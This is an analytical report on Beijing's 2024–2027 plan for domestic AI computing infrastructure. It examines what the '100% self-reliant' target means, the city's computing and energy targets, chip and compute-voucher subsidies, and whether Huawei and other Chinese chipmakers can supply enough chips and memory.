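# Beijing's plan for fully domestic AI computing infrastructure by 2027

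## What the 2024 plan says and what "100% self-reliant" means

On 24 April 2024, Beijing's municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology and the Beijing Communications Administration issued the Implementation Plan for Computing Infrastructure Construction (2024–2027). In it, Beijing's municipal government ("the city", as distinct from China's central government) set targets for the amount of AI computing in the capital, promised subsidies to companies that buy Chinese-made AI chips, and gave itself until 2027 to become self-reliant in AI computing infrastructure.

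The Chinese term behind "self-reliant" is 自主可控, literally "independent and controllable". Officials use it for technology that foreign suppliers or governments cannot cut off. Such a cutoff was a fresh concern in spring 2024. Reuters noted in *Beijing city to subsidise domestic AI chips, targets self-reliance by 2027* (2024) that US rules from late 2023 had stopped Nvidia, the American market leader, from exporting its A800, H800 and H100 chips to China.

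Reuters treated the plan as settled policy, but Jiang's report for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*, called it a draft. Even if the plan began as a draft, it did not remain one. It has an official document number, 京经信发〔2024〕25号, and the municipal justice bureau lists it under that number among the administrative normative documents (government rules that rank below laws and regulations) registered with the city in April 2025 (北京市司法局, 2025). The economy bureau also included it among the year's policy documents in its industrial yearbook, *北京工业年鉴 2025* (北京市经济和信息化局, 2025).

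Later rules that depend on the plan are better evidence than either. The bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) wrote a scheme for older data centres, *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）*, expressly to carry out the plan. It was still applying the plan in its 2026 rules for compute vouchers, *算力券政策申报说明*. The vouchers refund part of what a firm has paid to rent AI computing, and the bureau accepts only rented computing that meets the plan's requirements.

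### Chips, centres and petaflops

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, which make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The plan uses the term GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip Nvidia sells, although several Chinese products are not strictly GPUs. An AI computing centre (智算中心) is a data centre built around such chips, often with government backing. In 2024, Reuters described these centres as the major buyers of domestic AI chips.

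Planners measure computing capacity by speed. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, and 1 EFLOPS is 1,000 petaflops. In March 2025 the operators of a public AI computing platform in Beijing announced that it had passed 10 EFLOPS, which Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) equated with five million high-performance notebook computers. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), a state research institute, training a large foundation model from scratch takes an EFLOPS-class cluster with some ten thousand chips. A centre of a few hundred petaflops is enough to train or adjust small models and to run finished ones.

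A figure in EFLOPS is ambiguous unless it comes with a number format, because the same chip can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. Huawei's Ascend 950 machine, which links 1,024 chips into a single computer, delivers 1 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2 EFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. Shenzhen (深圳市) specified 16-bit numbers for its own target of 25 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2025, but summaries of Beijing's plan give no format for its main target of 45 EFLOPS. Meeting Beijing's target with Huawei's machines would take about 46,000 chips if it refers to 8-bit numbers and half as many if it refers to 4-bit numbers.

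### Size, energy and neighbours

The city wanted 45 EFLOPS of AI computing supply by 2025. It planned to build a few large clusters instead of many small, scattered sites. Two clusters of 10 EFLOPS each had priority, and the city named Haidian, Chaoyang, Yizhuang and the western districts of Shijingshan and Mentougou as places for EFLOPS-class computing. The public platform of March 2025 is about the size of one of the two priority clusters. The plan also sets a target of more than 200 model cases of AI computing being used in particular industries.

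In January 2026, Zhang Jinrui, an official of the city's economy bureau, told a press conference that Beijing would have about 200,000 petaflops, or 200 EFLOPS, by 2027, as China Daily (2026) reported. This is more than four times the 45 EFLOPS target set for two years earlier, but the two targets may not cover the same machines. The 45 EFLOPS was for AI computing alone, whereas China Daily described the new figure as total computing capacity, and CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm, described it as cumulative capacity to support the AI industry.

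The plan measures energy efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre draws divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.35, cooling and other overheads use 35% as much electricity as the computing equipment. New and enlarged AI computing centres should generally stay at or below 1.25, large advanced ones at or below 1.15, and existing data centres at or below 1.35. The city encourages owners of older sites to refit them or turn them into AI computing centres, and steers owners who do neither towards moving out or closing.

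The plan includes moving computing outside the city. It treats Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia as one computing region, with very large clusters for training trillion-parameter models and fast optical links to keep delays short. By January 2026, China Daily reported, the city was also looking to Ningxia and Qinghai, much further west, for computing capacity.

### The 2027 target

Accounts of the self-reliance target differ in more than their English wording. Reuters and Jiang each translated part of it, a Chinese brokerage summarised it for investors, and China Policy's short English briefing, *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*, gives a fourth version.

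| Account | What the city is to have by 2027 |
|---|---|
| Reuters | 100% self-reliance in the hardware and software of AI computing infrastructure |
| Jiang | Self-sufficiency in that infrastructure, with overall performance on par with leading domestic standards |
| Brokerage summary | The capability to build AI computing centres that are 100% self-reliant |
| China Policy | "100 percent domestic AI infrastructure" |

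The first three are probably pieces of one passage. Jiang's quotation has an ellipsis where the hardware and software in Reuters' version would fit, and the brokerage's phrase could easily be the clause that follows. That phrase, 具备100%自主可控智算中心建设能力, is the most informative of the four because it is in Chinese. It means that the city is to possess (具备) the capability (能力) to build AI computing centres that are 100% self-reliant. The percentage describes the centres the city will be able to build, not the ones it already has.

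The difference in wording matters a lot in practice. A city might have 100 EFLOPS of AI computing, 60 of them on Nvidia chips and 40 on Chinese ones. If it opens a new 5 EFLOPS centre in which every chip and every layer of software is Chinese, it has shown that it can build a 100% self-reliant centre, which meets the target as the brokerage words it. Yet only 45 of the city's 105 EFLOPS, or 43%, run on Chinese chips. China Policy's version, read literally, would require the city to remove its Nvidia chips.

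Jiang's clause about performance makes the target even easier to meet. It compares a centre with the best that China has, so a centre could pass while running well behind the fastest Nvidia systems. But the target is strict about foreign components, because "100%" excludes even those that are hard to replace. If Reuters' wording is right, the software has to be self-reliant too.

Shanghai and Tianjin both set targets for what is in use. In March 2025, Shanghai's economy commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) set a target of 200 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2027, with more than 70% of it self-reliant, in *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）*. If the total is 200 EFLOPS, the self-reliant share would be over 140. Tianjin's plan, reprinted by the chip-industry news site Laoyaoba, aims for domestic chips to make up more than 60% of those in use in the city's computing centres by 2026, with AI computing of over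 10 EFLOPS.

These two percentages are not directly comparable either, because Shanghai counts computing power and Tianjin appears to count chips. If foreign chips are faster, a given percentage is easier to reach by counting chips. For example, if each foreign chip does twice the work of a domestic one, a city where 60% of the chips are domestic gets only 43% of its computing power from them.

Still, both goals are harder to meet with a showcase project than Beijing's is. The imaginary city above would have to add more than 100 EFLOPS of Chinese computing to pass Shanghai's 70% mark without switching anything off. Beijing's "100%" may well be the easiest of the three goals to declare achieved, even though it sounds the most ambitious.

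### Three meanings of "domestic"

How easy it is to make a centre self-reliant depends on what "self-reliant" means, especially for its chips. A chip can be called domestic because a Chinese company designed it or because a factory in China made it. The strictest definition requires the whole supply chain to be domestic, including the factory's machines and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that advanced AI chips need.

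Huawei designed the Ascend 910, which Reuters singled out in 2024 as a potential alternative to Nvidia's products, so the chip passes a test of domestic design. Whether it passes a test of domestic manufacture depends on where each batch was made. If Huawei had one batch made at a foundry abroad and another at a foundry in China, only the second would pass, though both would carry the same label and run the same software. Even the Chinese batch would fail the strictest test if its memory came from another country, such as South Korea, or if the foundry depended on Dutch lithography machines.

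The literal meaning of 自主可控 favours the strictest test. US export controls cover HBM and chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips, so a foreign government can still cut off the supply of a Chinese-designed chip that depends on foreign HBM or equipment. But there is a case for a looser reading. Installed chips keep working whatever happens to their supply chain, and the operator of a computing centre may care mainly about having a supplier that Washington cannot order to stop selling and servicing its products. A Chinese designer with a good stock of parts might meet that need, at least for a few years.

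The city does not seem to have chosen between these readings. In Reuters' translation, the subsidy clause covers "domestically controlled GPU chips", which specifies control but not the place of manufacture. Jiang wrote of "domestic-designed and manufactured GPUs", but that is the reporter's interpretation, not a quotation from the plan. The city also uses the same term for software. Another municipal plan from 2024, the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, called for three to five foundation models that were "independently controllable (自主可控)", as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

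Subsidy rules do little to define "self-reliant." The development zone in Yizhuang (北京经济技术开发区, *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南*) rewards cloud companies for services that run on "fully domestic" (全国产化) AI chips. The condition does not specify which stages of production have to be Chinese, though it sounds stricter than 自主可控. One of the voucher rules of 北京市经济和信息化局 bars support for computing equipment that central-government departments have declared a security risk or advised against using.

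On the design test, the 2027 goal looks close to met. 杨 reported that at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Huawei showed a working Ascend 950 machine and the supercomputer maker Sugon presented a cluster of 100,000 chips, which 杨 described as "all-domestic". The report defines that term no better than the Yizhuang rules do, and exhibits are weak evidence of whether the memory and factory equipment are Chinese. They do show that Chinese companies can offer complete systems at the scale the city has in mind. On the strictest test, the goal depends on Chinese makers of memory and chipmaking tools, and the city has much less influence over them than over the buyers of computing.

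### The five-year plans of 2026

Beijing's municipal congress approved the city's main plan for 2026–2030, 北京市人民政府's *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), on 29 January 2026. One of the narrower plans the city has drawn up under it, 北京市人民政府's *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, covers the digital economy and discusses AI computing in some detail. The digital economy plan does not include the 2027 target or give any percentage for self-reliance, either in its twelve headline indicators or in its text.

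The aim of self-reliance remains, but without the number. Under a heading about raising the level of "self-reliance and control" (自主可控), the city promises "full-stack independent innovation" (全栈自主创新) in AI computing infrastructure, a platform for testing new domestic computing hardware, and a greater capability to build clusters of 100,000 chips. These promises again concern what the city will be able to build. The plan for high-end industry, also from the Beijing municipal government, similarly promises a marked rise in self-reliant capability by 2030, and its table of seventeen indicators doesn't include a share for domestic chips.

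The city has not necessarily abandoned the goal. A plan with targets for 2030 need not repeat a 2027 milestone, and the voucher rules show that the 2024 plan is still in use. But neither of the later plans replaces the goal with a measurable target, such as the share of computing that Shanghai adopted.

The digital economy plan has since added detail to the regional part of the 2024 plan. It includes a "Galaxy Computing Corridor" (银河算廊) of very large clusters, with sites in outlying districts of Beijing and in Tianjin, Hebei, Inner Mongolia and Shanxi. Delays are to stay within 1 millisecond inside Beijing, 3 milliseconds in the surrounding area and 5 milliseconds to the west.

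Beijing has kept its energy target for data centres but moved the date from 2027 to 2030. In 2024 the economy bureau wanted the average PUE of the city's data centres below 1.35 by 2027. The digital economy plan puts existing data centres at 1.40 in 2025 and makes "below 1.35" a binding target for 2030, which suggests that officials no longer expect to reach it by 2027. Readers can see this delay because the plan's table gives a 2025 baseline and a target for PUE, but the table gives neither for self-reliance.

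## What the subsidies pay and to whom

The 2024 plan offers money to companies that buy domestic AI chips to provide computing services, but does not state the amount. In Reuters' translation, the support is "based on a certain percentage of their investment", and Jiang also reported that the city had not disclosed the figure. A 2% refund would hardly affect a purchasing decision, but a 30% refund could make up for a domestic chip being much slower than its foreign rival.

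### The search for a city rate

If the city has set a subsidy rate for chip purchases, it probably pays the subsidy from its High-End, Precision and Sophisticated Industrial Development Fund (高精尖产业发展资金), which also pays for compute vouchers. Under draft rules, the economy bureau runs the fund and the city's finance bureau sets and supervises its budget. The English version of the guide to the fund's 2024 round (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) includes support for using domestic chips in AI computing centres, but it gives no percentage and refers applicants to the attachments of later notices.

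The best evidence that a city subsidy exists comes from the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area in Yizhuang ("the zone"), which has its own chip subsidy. The zone's 2025 guide for applicants excludes any firm that has received a municipal subsidy for buying domestic AI chips. This suggests that the city offers one, but officials may have added the clause as a precaution, since the city's voucher rules contain a similar clause about other municipal support for computing. The zone's clause does not indicate the city subsidy's rate.

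An ordinary chip buyer could probably get at most 30 million yuan (about US$4 million) from the city. In July 2026 Chen Zhaohui, a deputy director of the economy bureau, promised up to that amount for qualifying "computing deployment", software upgrades and first-of-their-kind AI solutions, according to 华尔街见闻's *算力部署、软件智能技改、“模型首方案” ……北京最高补贴3000万*. Chen did not mention a percentage or a condition about chips, but 30 million yuan is also the most the bureau pays for compute vouchers and for energy refits. If the same limit applies to chip purchases, a company that spent 1 billion yuan on chips would get back at most 3%, whatever the official rate.

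The fund normally gives each applicant one award, but major municipal projects and key enterprises can be exempt from that limit and apply under plans that the municipal government reviews. Very large buyers may be able to use this route, and any support that officials set case by case would not appear in the published rates.

Two other awards come close to being chip subsidies. The economy bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) rewards the lead supplier of a domestic IT system that is the first to meet a typical need in a key industry. The award is 15% of the payments received for the system's software and services, expressly excluding payments for servers and AI cards. In November 2026 the zone offered up to 30 million yuan for the first use and pilot testing of new products, including supernode servers, which link many AI chips into one computer (每日经济新闻, *北京：支持超节点服务器、AI终端、超级智能体、量子计算云平台、下一代移动通信等新技术新产品*, 2026).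 Makers of domestic AI hardware could receive this money, but officials set the amount by judging how novel and widely useful the product is, so there is no subsidy rate for hardware here either.

### The development zone's 10% refund

The zone does publish a rate for AI servers. It refunds up to 10% of what a cloud company spends on servers with domestic AI chips, with a limit of 10 million yuan a year for each company. To qualify in the 2025 round, a company had to:

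- operate in the 225 square kilometres of Yizhuang New Town, with no major penalties in the past three years
- sell AI computing as a cloud service and be on the zone's whitelist of data centres
- run the service on fully domestic AI chips, with servers inside the zone and at least five client companies
- have no ownership or control ties to the server supplier or the clients
- have signed both the purchase contract and the service contracts during 2024
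- have received no municipal subsidy for buying domestic AI chips

These conditions leave out many buyers. An AI developer that buys chips only to train its own models gets nothing, because it has no clients for the computing. Huawei, which designs chips and also runs a cloud business, could not claim for servers it supplied to itself. Buyers also needed enough money to pay the full price first, because the refund comes late. Companies applied between 10 and 21 November 2025 for servers they had ordered in 2024, and had to submit invoices and bank records.

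The limit makes the refund much less generous for large orders:

| Spending on servers | Refund | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million yuan | 6 million yuan | 10% |
| 200 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 5% |
| 1 billion yuan | 10 million yuan | 1% |

Spending above 100 million yuan earns no further refund. A full 10% refund covers the price difference only if domestic servers cost at most about 11% more than foreign ones for the same work. For the company spending 1 billion yuan, the limit is about 1%. The scheme might persuade a small cloud company to try domestic chips, but it is close to irrelevant for the largest orders.

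The zone adds contracts together, so splitting an order among several suppliers does not increase the subsidy. Spreading the order over two years might, but the 2024 policy behind the scheme also limits each project to 10 million yuan in total.

### Compute vouchers

The larger published subsidies go to companies that rent computing. In 2024, the city (北京市人民政府) offered vouchers that refunded up to 20% of a rental contract, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year per company. It raised the limit to 30 million yuan in its 2025 rules, then divided applicants into four groups in its 2026 rules.

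| Year and applicant | Highest refund | Limit | Rent at which the limit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: software and manufacturing companies | 20% | 2 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| 2025: large AI projects | 20% | 30 million yuan | 150 million yuan |
| 2026: AI research institutions | 50% | 30 million yuan | 60 million yuan |
| 2026: large industrial and software projects | 20% | 5 million yuan | 25 million yuan |
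| 2026: open-source projects | 20% | 1 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| 2026: newly registered models and agents | 10% | 300,000 yuan | 3 million yuan |

In 2025 the city reserved the vouchers for big users. Companies training large models and companies offering models as an online service each needed a project with at least 80 million yuan of computing. The online services also had to serve more than 500 companies and process a trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). Developers of general-purpose AI agents needed 20 million yuan of computing and 50,000 daily users.

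The 2026 rules are much less generous to companies. A company that rented 150 million yuan of computing could get back 30 million under the 2025 rules but only 5 million under the 2026 rules. Projects in the group for large companies must use at least 20 million yuan of computing, so every award at the full rate falls between 4 million and 5 million yuan. The 50% rate is for research institutions working on robotics, AI for science, agents and "world models", which simulate an environment. Developers of open-source projects don't have to apply. Platforms such as Baidu's and Alibaba's clouds submit the usage records, and the city pays the developers directly.

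The city may become more generous again. In July 2026, several of its departments promised more support through compute vouchers and encouraged districts to try vouchers for tokens and agent services, according to 第一财经's *北京：鼓励发展Token（词元）经济 加大算力券等支持力度* (2026).

A company can combine city and district vouchers. For the first half of 2026, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (北京经济技术开发区) refunded up to 30% of GPU rental, with a limit of 20 million yuan a year. Under a draft policy, Beijing's "sub-centre", the administrative district in Tongzhou, would also offer up to 30%, but no more than 500,000 yuan a year, and would recommend companies for city and national vouchers. Under the city's rules, national, city and district money together may cover at most half of the approved cost of a single computing contract.

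Suppose a company in the zone rents 20 million yuan of GPU time in the months that both schemes cover, and qualifies for the full 20% from the city and 30% from the zone. The city pays 4 million yuan and the zone pays 6 million, which together cover half the rental cost. A research institution that already gets 50% from the city cannot also receive district money for the same contract.

The city's science and technology commission added a smaller voucher for small technology companies in September 2026. Beijing Youth Daily reported that it covers up to 25% of a rental contract, with a yearly limit of 500,000 yuan for companies in recognised incubators and 200,000 yuan for others.

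### How vouchers steer demand

Beijing's 2024 vouchers did not favour domestic chips. Their conditions covered the applicant's industry and what it used the computing for, but not the chips. Since 2025 the rented computing has had to meet the requirements of the city's 2024 plan, and the supplier has had to certify in writing that it does. The voucher rules do not list those requirements. They may include the use of domestic chips, but they could also be limited to the plan's energy-efficiency standards, which a data centre full of Nvidia chips could meet.

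The city went further in 2026 by refusing to support computing equipment that central-government departments have explicitly declared a security risk or advised against using. The clause names no company, but it is reasonable to infer that it is aimed at Nvidia, given the central government's warnings about Nvidia chips. A published warning would clearly count, but the word "explicitly" (明确) may exclude a regulator's private advice to a company. The city doesn't need to keep its own blacklist, because equipment loses its subsidy whenever a central department issues a new warning about it, without any change to the voucher rules.

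If the clause does cover Nvidia chips, it gives some companies a much stronger incentive to use domestic computing than the zone's refund on servers does. For the same work, domestic computing is cheaper with a 20% voucher if its price is less than 25% higher, and with a 50% voucher if its price is less than double. The limits weaken this incentive too, because a company that rents 100 million yuan of computing gets at most 5 million back under the 2026 rules, enough to offset a price difference of about 5%.

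The city encourages but does not require domestic chips and software for the small-company vouchers. Suppliers must be able to offer at least 300 petaflops and be equipped to provide AI computing in Beijing.

### Converting old data centres

The city also promises support to owners who turn older data centres into AI computing centres, but again gives no rate. Under the economy bureau's scheme, officials will pick the best conversions from those that are large and green enough and consider giving them "certain support" (一定支持). The bureau mentions "relevant requirements" but does not say whether these include using domestic chips.

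For refits that save energy, the city pays owners up to 1,200 yuan for each tonne of coal equivalent saved, or up to 30% of the investment in measures such as saving water and using renewable energy, with a limit of 30 million yuan for each project. Owners cannot take both the refit award and the conversion support for the same data centre.

From 2026, data centres with a PUE above 1.35 pay a surcharge of 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or 0.5 yuan if the PUE is above 1.7, on the part of their electricity that exceeds the standard. At a PUE of 1.5, the excess is (1.5 − 1.35) / 1.5, or 10% of the total, so a site that uses 50 million kilowatt-hours a year pays 1 million yuan. At a PUE of 1.8, the excess is 25%, and the same site pays 6.25 million yuan. Surcharges of this size may well push owners to refit, convert or close sites, but they apply equally to sites with foreign and domestic chips.

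### 700 million yuan or 7 billion

News reports differ by a factor of ten on how much the city has paid in computing subsidies since 2023. The figure comes from the January 2026 press conference where Zhang Jinrui announced the city's capacity goal for 2027. China Daily, carrying a report by the state news agency Xinhua, put the total at over 700 million yuan (about US$100 million), while CGTN put it at over 7 billion yuan (about US$1 billion). Both reported that nearly 100 companies had cut their computing costs by more than 15%.

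The smaller figure, 700 million yuan, is almost certainly right. A total of 7 billion yuan would average 70 million for each of the 100 companies. The city capped vouchers at 2 million yuan per company for 2024 and 30 million in the 2025 round. An average of more than double those caps combined would require very large payments in 2023 or from other programmes.

The reported savings also fit a total of 700 million yuan better than one of 7 billion. If 7 billion yuan covered 15% of the companies' computing bills, those bills came to about 47 billion, or 470 million for each company. But 32 million yuan of vouchers would have covered only about 7% of a bill that size. If the total was 700 million, the average bill was 47 million yuan and the average refund was 7 million, well within the 2025 limit.

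Shanghai offered 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, covering up to 30% of rent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Beijing's 700 million is similar, whereas 7 billion would be almost twelve times as much. CGTN's figure of 7 billion may be a translation error. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (亿), so 700 million is "7亿", and someone who mistook the unit for a billion would get 7 billion.

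Even the correct total shows little about domestic chips, because it isn't broken down by type of chip. The 2024 rules let companies claim subsidies for renting Nvidia chips, so some of the money may have gone toward those rentals.

It is even harder to tell whether the subsidies changed what companies bought. The 2025 vouchers covered rent from 21 May 2024, and the zone's refund covered servers ordered from 1 January 2024, almost four months before the city issued its plan. Some companies were therefore paid for decisions they had already made. Others may have chosen domestic chips because export controls kept them from getting the Nvidia chips they wanted. Comparing cloud companies inside the zone with similar ones just outside it would be more informative than payment totals, since only those inside can claim the 10%.

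## Whether Chinese chipmakers can supply enough

A subsidy for domestic AI chips helps only if buyers can get the chips. When the city issued its plan in 2024, Huawei's Ascend was the leading alternative to Nvidia, and Huawei is still by far the largest Chinese supplier. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chip companies produce.

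The plan calls for developers to adapt large models to self-reliant chips, and published accounts of it mention no list of favoured vendors. This leaves room for smaller companies, including Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlunxin (the chip arm of the search company Baidu), which all have their headquarters in Beijing. Hygon, which makes server processors as well as AI chips, has its registered office in Tianjin. MetaX is in Shanghai, and Huawei is in Shenzhen. Cambricon is probably Huawei's strongest rival. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that the two were set to dominate the country's AI server market.

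Operators in Beijing can use chips from several suppliers. The cloud service of state-owned China Mobile works with chips from Huawei, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Enflame and Alibaba's T-Head, according to 北京日报's *京北算力版图再扩容 约10万平方米算力中心明年开建* (2026). But having more chip designers adds little to the total supply if they all need the same factories and memory. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and the technology site Tom's Hardware noted that it would have to compete with Huawei for factory capacity and memory.

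### From wafer to cluster

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory beside them. Huawei designs the dies and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints them on silicon wafers. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of SMIC's factories. SMIC instead uses older machines, exposing the same layer several times to draw finer lines than one exposure allows, which is slower and more expensive. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

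Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cited a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts after April 2027 would be finished too late for a 2027 target.

Many dies come out of the factory with defects. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially as its area grows. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would at the same defect density. The same formula gives 18% for the dies of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for those of the 950, which measure about 400. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so by these estimates SMIC gets roughly three times as many good dies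 per wafer with the new design, which is probably why Huawei shrank them.

Poor yield raises costs, but it probably isn't the main limit on production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month for advanced chips in 2026. At a yield of 35%, a million Ascend 950s would take about 4,000 of those wafers. Even at a third of that yield, Huawei would need only about a fifth of SMIC's capacity.

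Memory is the bigger problem. An AI chip sits idle when data arrives too slowly, so the best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which exchanges data with the processor through thousands of tiny wires. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides HBM into three parts: the memory dies, a base die that routes signals, and the packaging that joins the stacked dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, faces a different bottleneck in each.

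Huawei has so far relied on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues calculated that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung and mostly just before US restrictions took effect. They also calculated that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and Korean memory inside Huawei's 910C. Epoch AI expects the last of the stockpiled memory to go into chips in 2026.

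It is unclear how much HBM China makes. In mid-2026, Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed Korean reports that CXMT was still testing HBM3 and unlikely to mass-produce it that year. In September, the market research company TrendForce relayed a report that CXMT had begun making the more advanced HBM3E on a small scale and planned a large expansion in 2027. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume. But Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it, so buyers of the newest Ascend cannot check from public information whether its memory is Chinese.

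Even Chinese HBM depends on foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT could still buy Japanese tools for making the vertical connections through each stack. According to *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* in Tom's Hardware, Naura and two other Chinese companies are developing machines for assembling the stacks.

Chinese industry is relatively strong at packaging, which joins logic and memory on a shared base. But a single fault can ruin a whole package, including its scarce HBM, and Epoch AI assumes in its calculations that one in five 910Cs fails at this stage.

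Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 Ascend chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that scale, so performance depends on how well software confines heavy traffic to neighbouring chips. The larger system also uses more power and has more parts that can fail. In 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that even the switches in Huawei's clusters came from TSMC, through shell companies.

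### How many chips in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch reached the 2026 figure by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory could support. Measured by speed, those chips would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

Their figures also imply that a 910C performs about 0.78 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. They count each Ascend 950 as about half an H100, which leaves roughly 340,000 H100-equivalents for 430,000 910Cs, or 0.79 each, and an H100 performs 0.989 petaflops. The newer 950 probably reaches only 0.5, because its published speed is 1 petaflop with 8-bit numbers and chips of this kind typically run at half speed with 16-bit ones.

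| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Petaflops (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 335,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and its smaller rival XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

About 43% of this computing power depends on foreign HBM. The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the calculation because it is based on counting unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products as sales of restricted memory. Epoch AI itself calls the estimate highly speculative. However, the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units.

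Forecasts from 2025 were much lower. Patel and colleagues thought that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies in all. At two dies per chip, as in the 910C, 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips.

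The forecasts differ mainly because of Huawei's 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total. Huawei built the chip around slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. The two forecasts are much closer on Chinese HBM, but Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, which published the earlier forecast, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the figures were independent.

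If Downing is right that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume, the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Without any of those chips, Huawei's output would be about 14% lower, at roughly 750,000 petaflops. Total supply would fall only modestly, but the loss would be a serious setback for anyone who wants a fully Chinese chip.

### What the city needs

The city of Beijing had 82,000 petaflops of AI computing in mid-2026, including 22,000 added since January, according to 每经网's *北京：下半年将布局建设Token工厂 力争新增智能算力5万P* (2026). It must have started the year with about 60,000, well above the 45,000 that the 2024 plan set for 2025, if officials counted both the same way. *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026) reported that the city wanted another 50,000 in the second half of the year, which would take it past 130,000.

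Beijing's January 2026 goal of about 200,000 petaflops by 2027 is for total capacity, so existing machines count towards it, including any with Nvidia chips. In mid-2026 the city still had 118,000 petaflops to add. Neither China Daily nor CGTN said which number format the goal uses or what share of the capacity would be domestic. The format is probably 16-bit, because Shenzhen uses it for its own target and Zhangjiakou, which borders Beijing, uses it to report its capacity.

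| | Petaflops | In 910Cs | In 950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2027 goal | 200,000 | 256,000 | 400,000 |
| Still to add after June 2026 | 118,000 | 151,000 | 236,000 |
| Planned for the second half of 2026 | 50,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |

With the 910C's speed rounded up to 0.8 petaflops, the whole goal requires 250,000 chips and the half-year requires 62,500. If the city counts its 950s at their 8-bit speed, it needs half as many of them.

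In September 2026, China Mobile installed a system of about 1,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Beijing's Changping district, Beijing Daily reported. Supplying the 50,000 petaflops would take a hundred such systems.

### Competing for the same chips

China should have enough chips for the plan. Beijing needs 118,000 petaflops over eighteen months, and Huawei alone makes about 870,000 petaflops of Ascend chips a year. Even the 50,000 petaflops planned for the second half of 2026 are only about 12% of half a year's Ascend output. Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers add to the supply.

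But Beijing is one buyer among many. Data centres in Zhangjiakou that serve companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba already have 260,000 petaflops, more than Beijing's goal for 2027, according to 北京日报. Shanghai's target implies more than 140,000 petaflops of self-reliant computing by 2027. Liu (2026) reported in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* that China's largest AI companies were buying more domestic chips, under direct pressure from the central government.

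Some of this competition may not be real. In July 2026, Zhang Yuhang, an official at the Beijing municipal government's economy bureau, described the city's approach as building a base inside Beijing and finding more computing outside it. China Daily reported plans for large clusters in Hebei, the province that includes Zhangjiakou. If Beijing counts the computing it secures in Hebei, a chip in Zhangjiakou could count toward both cities' goals.

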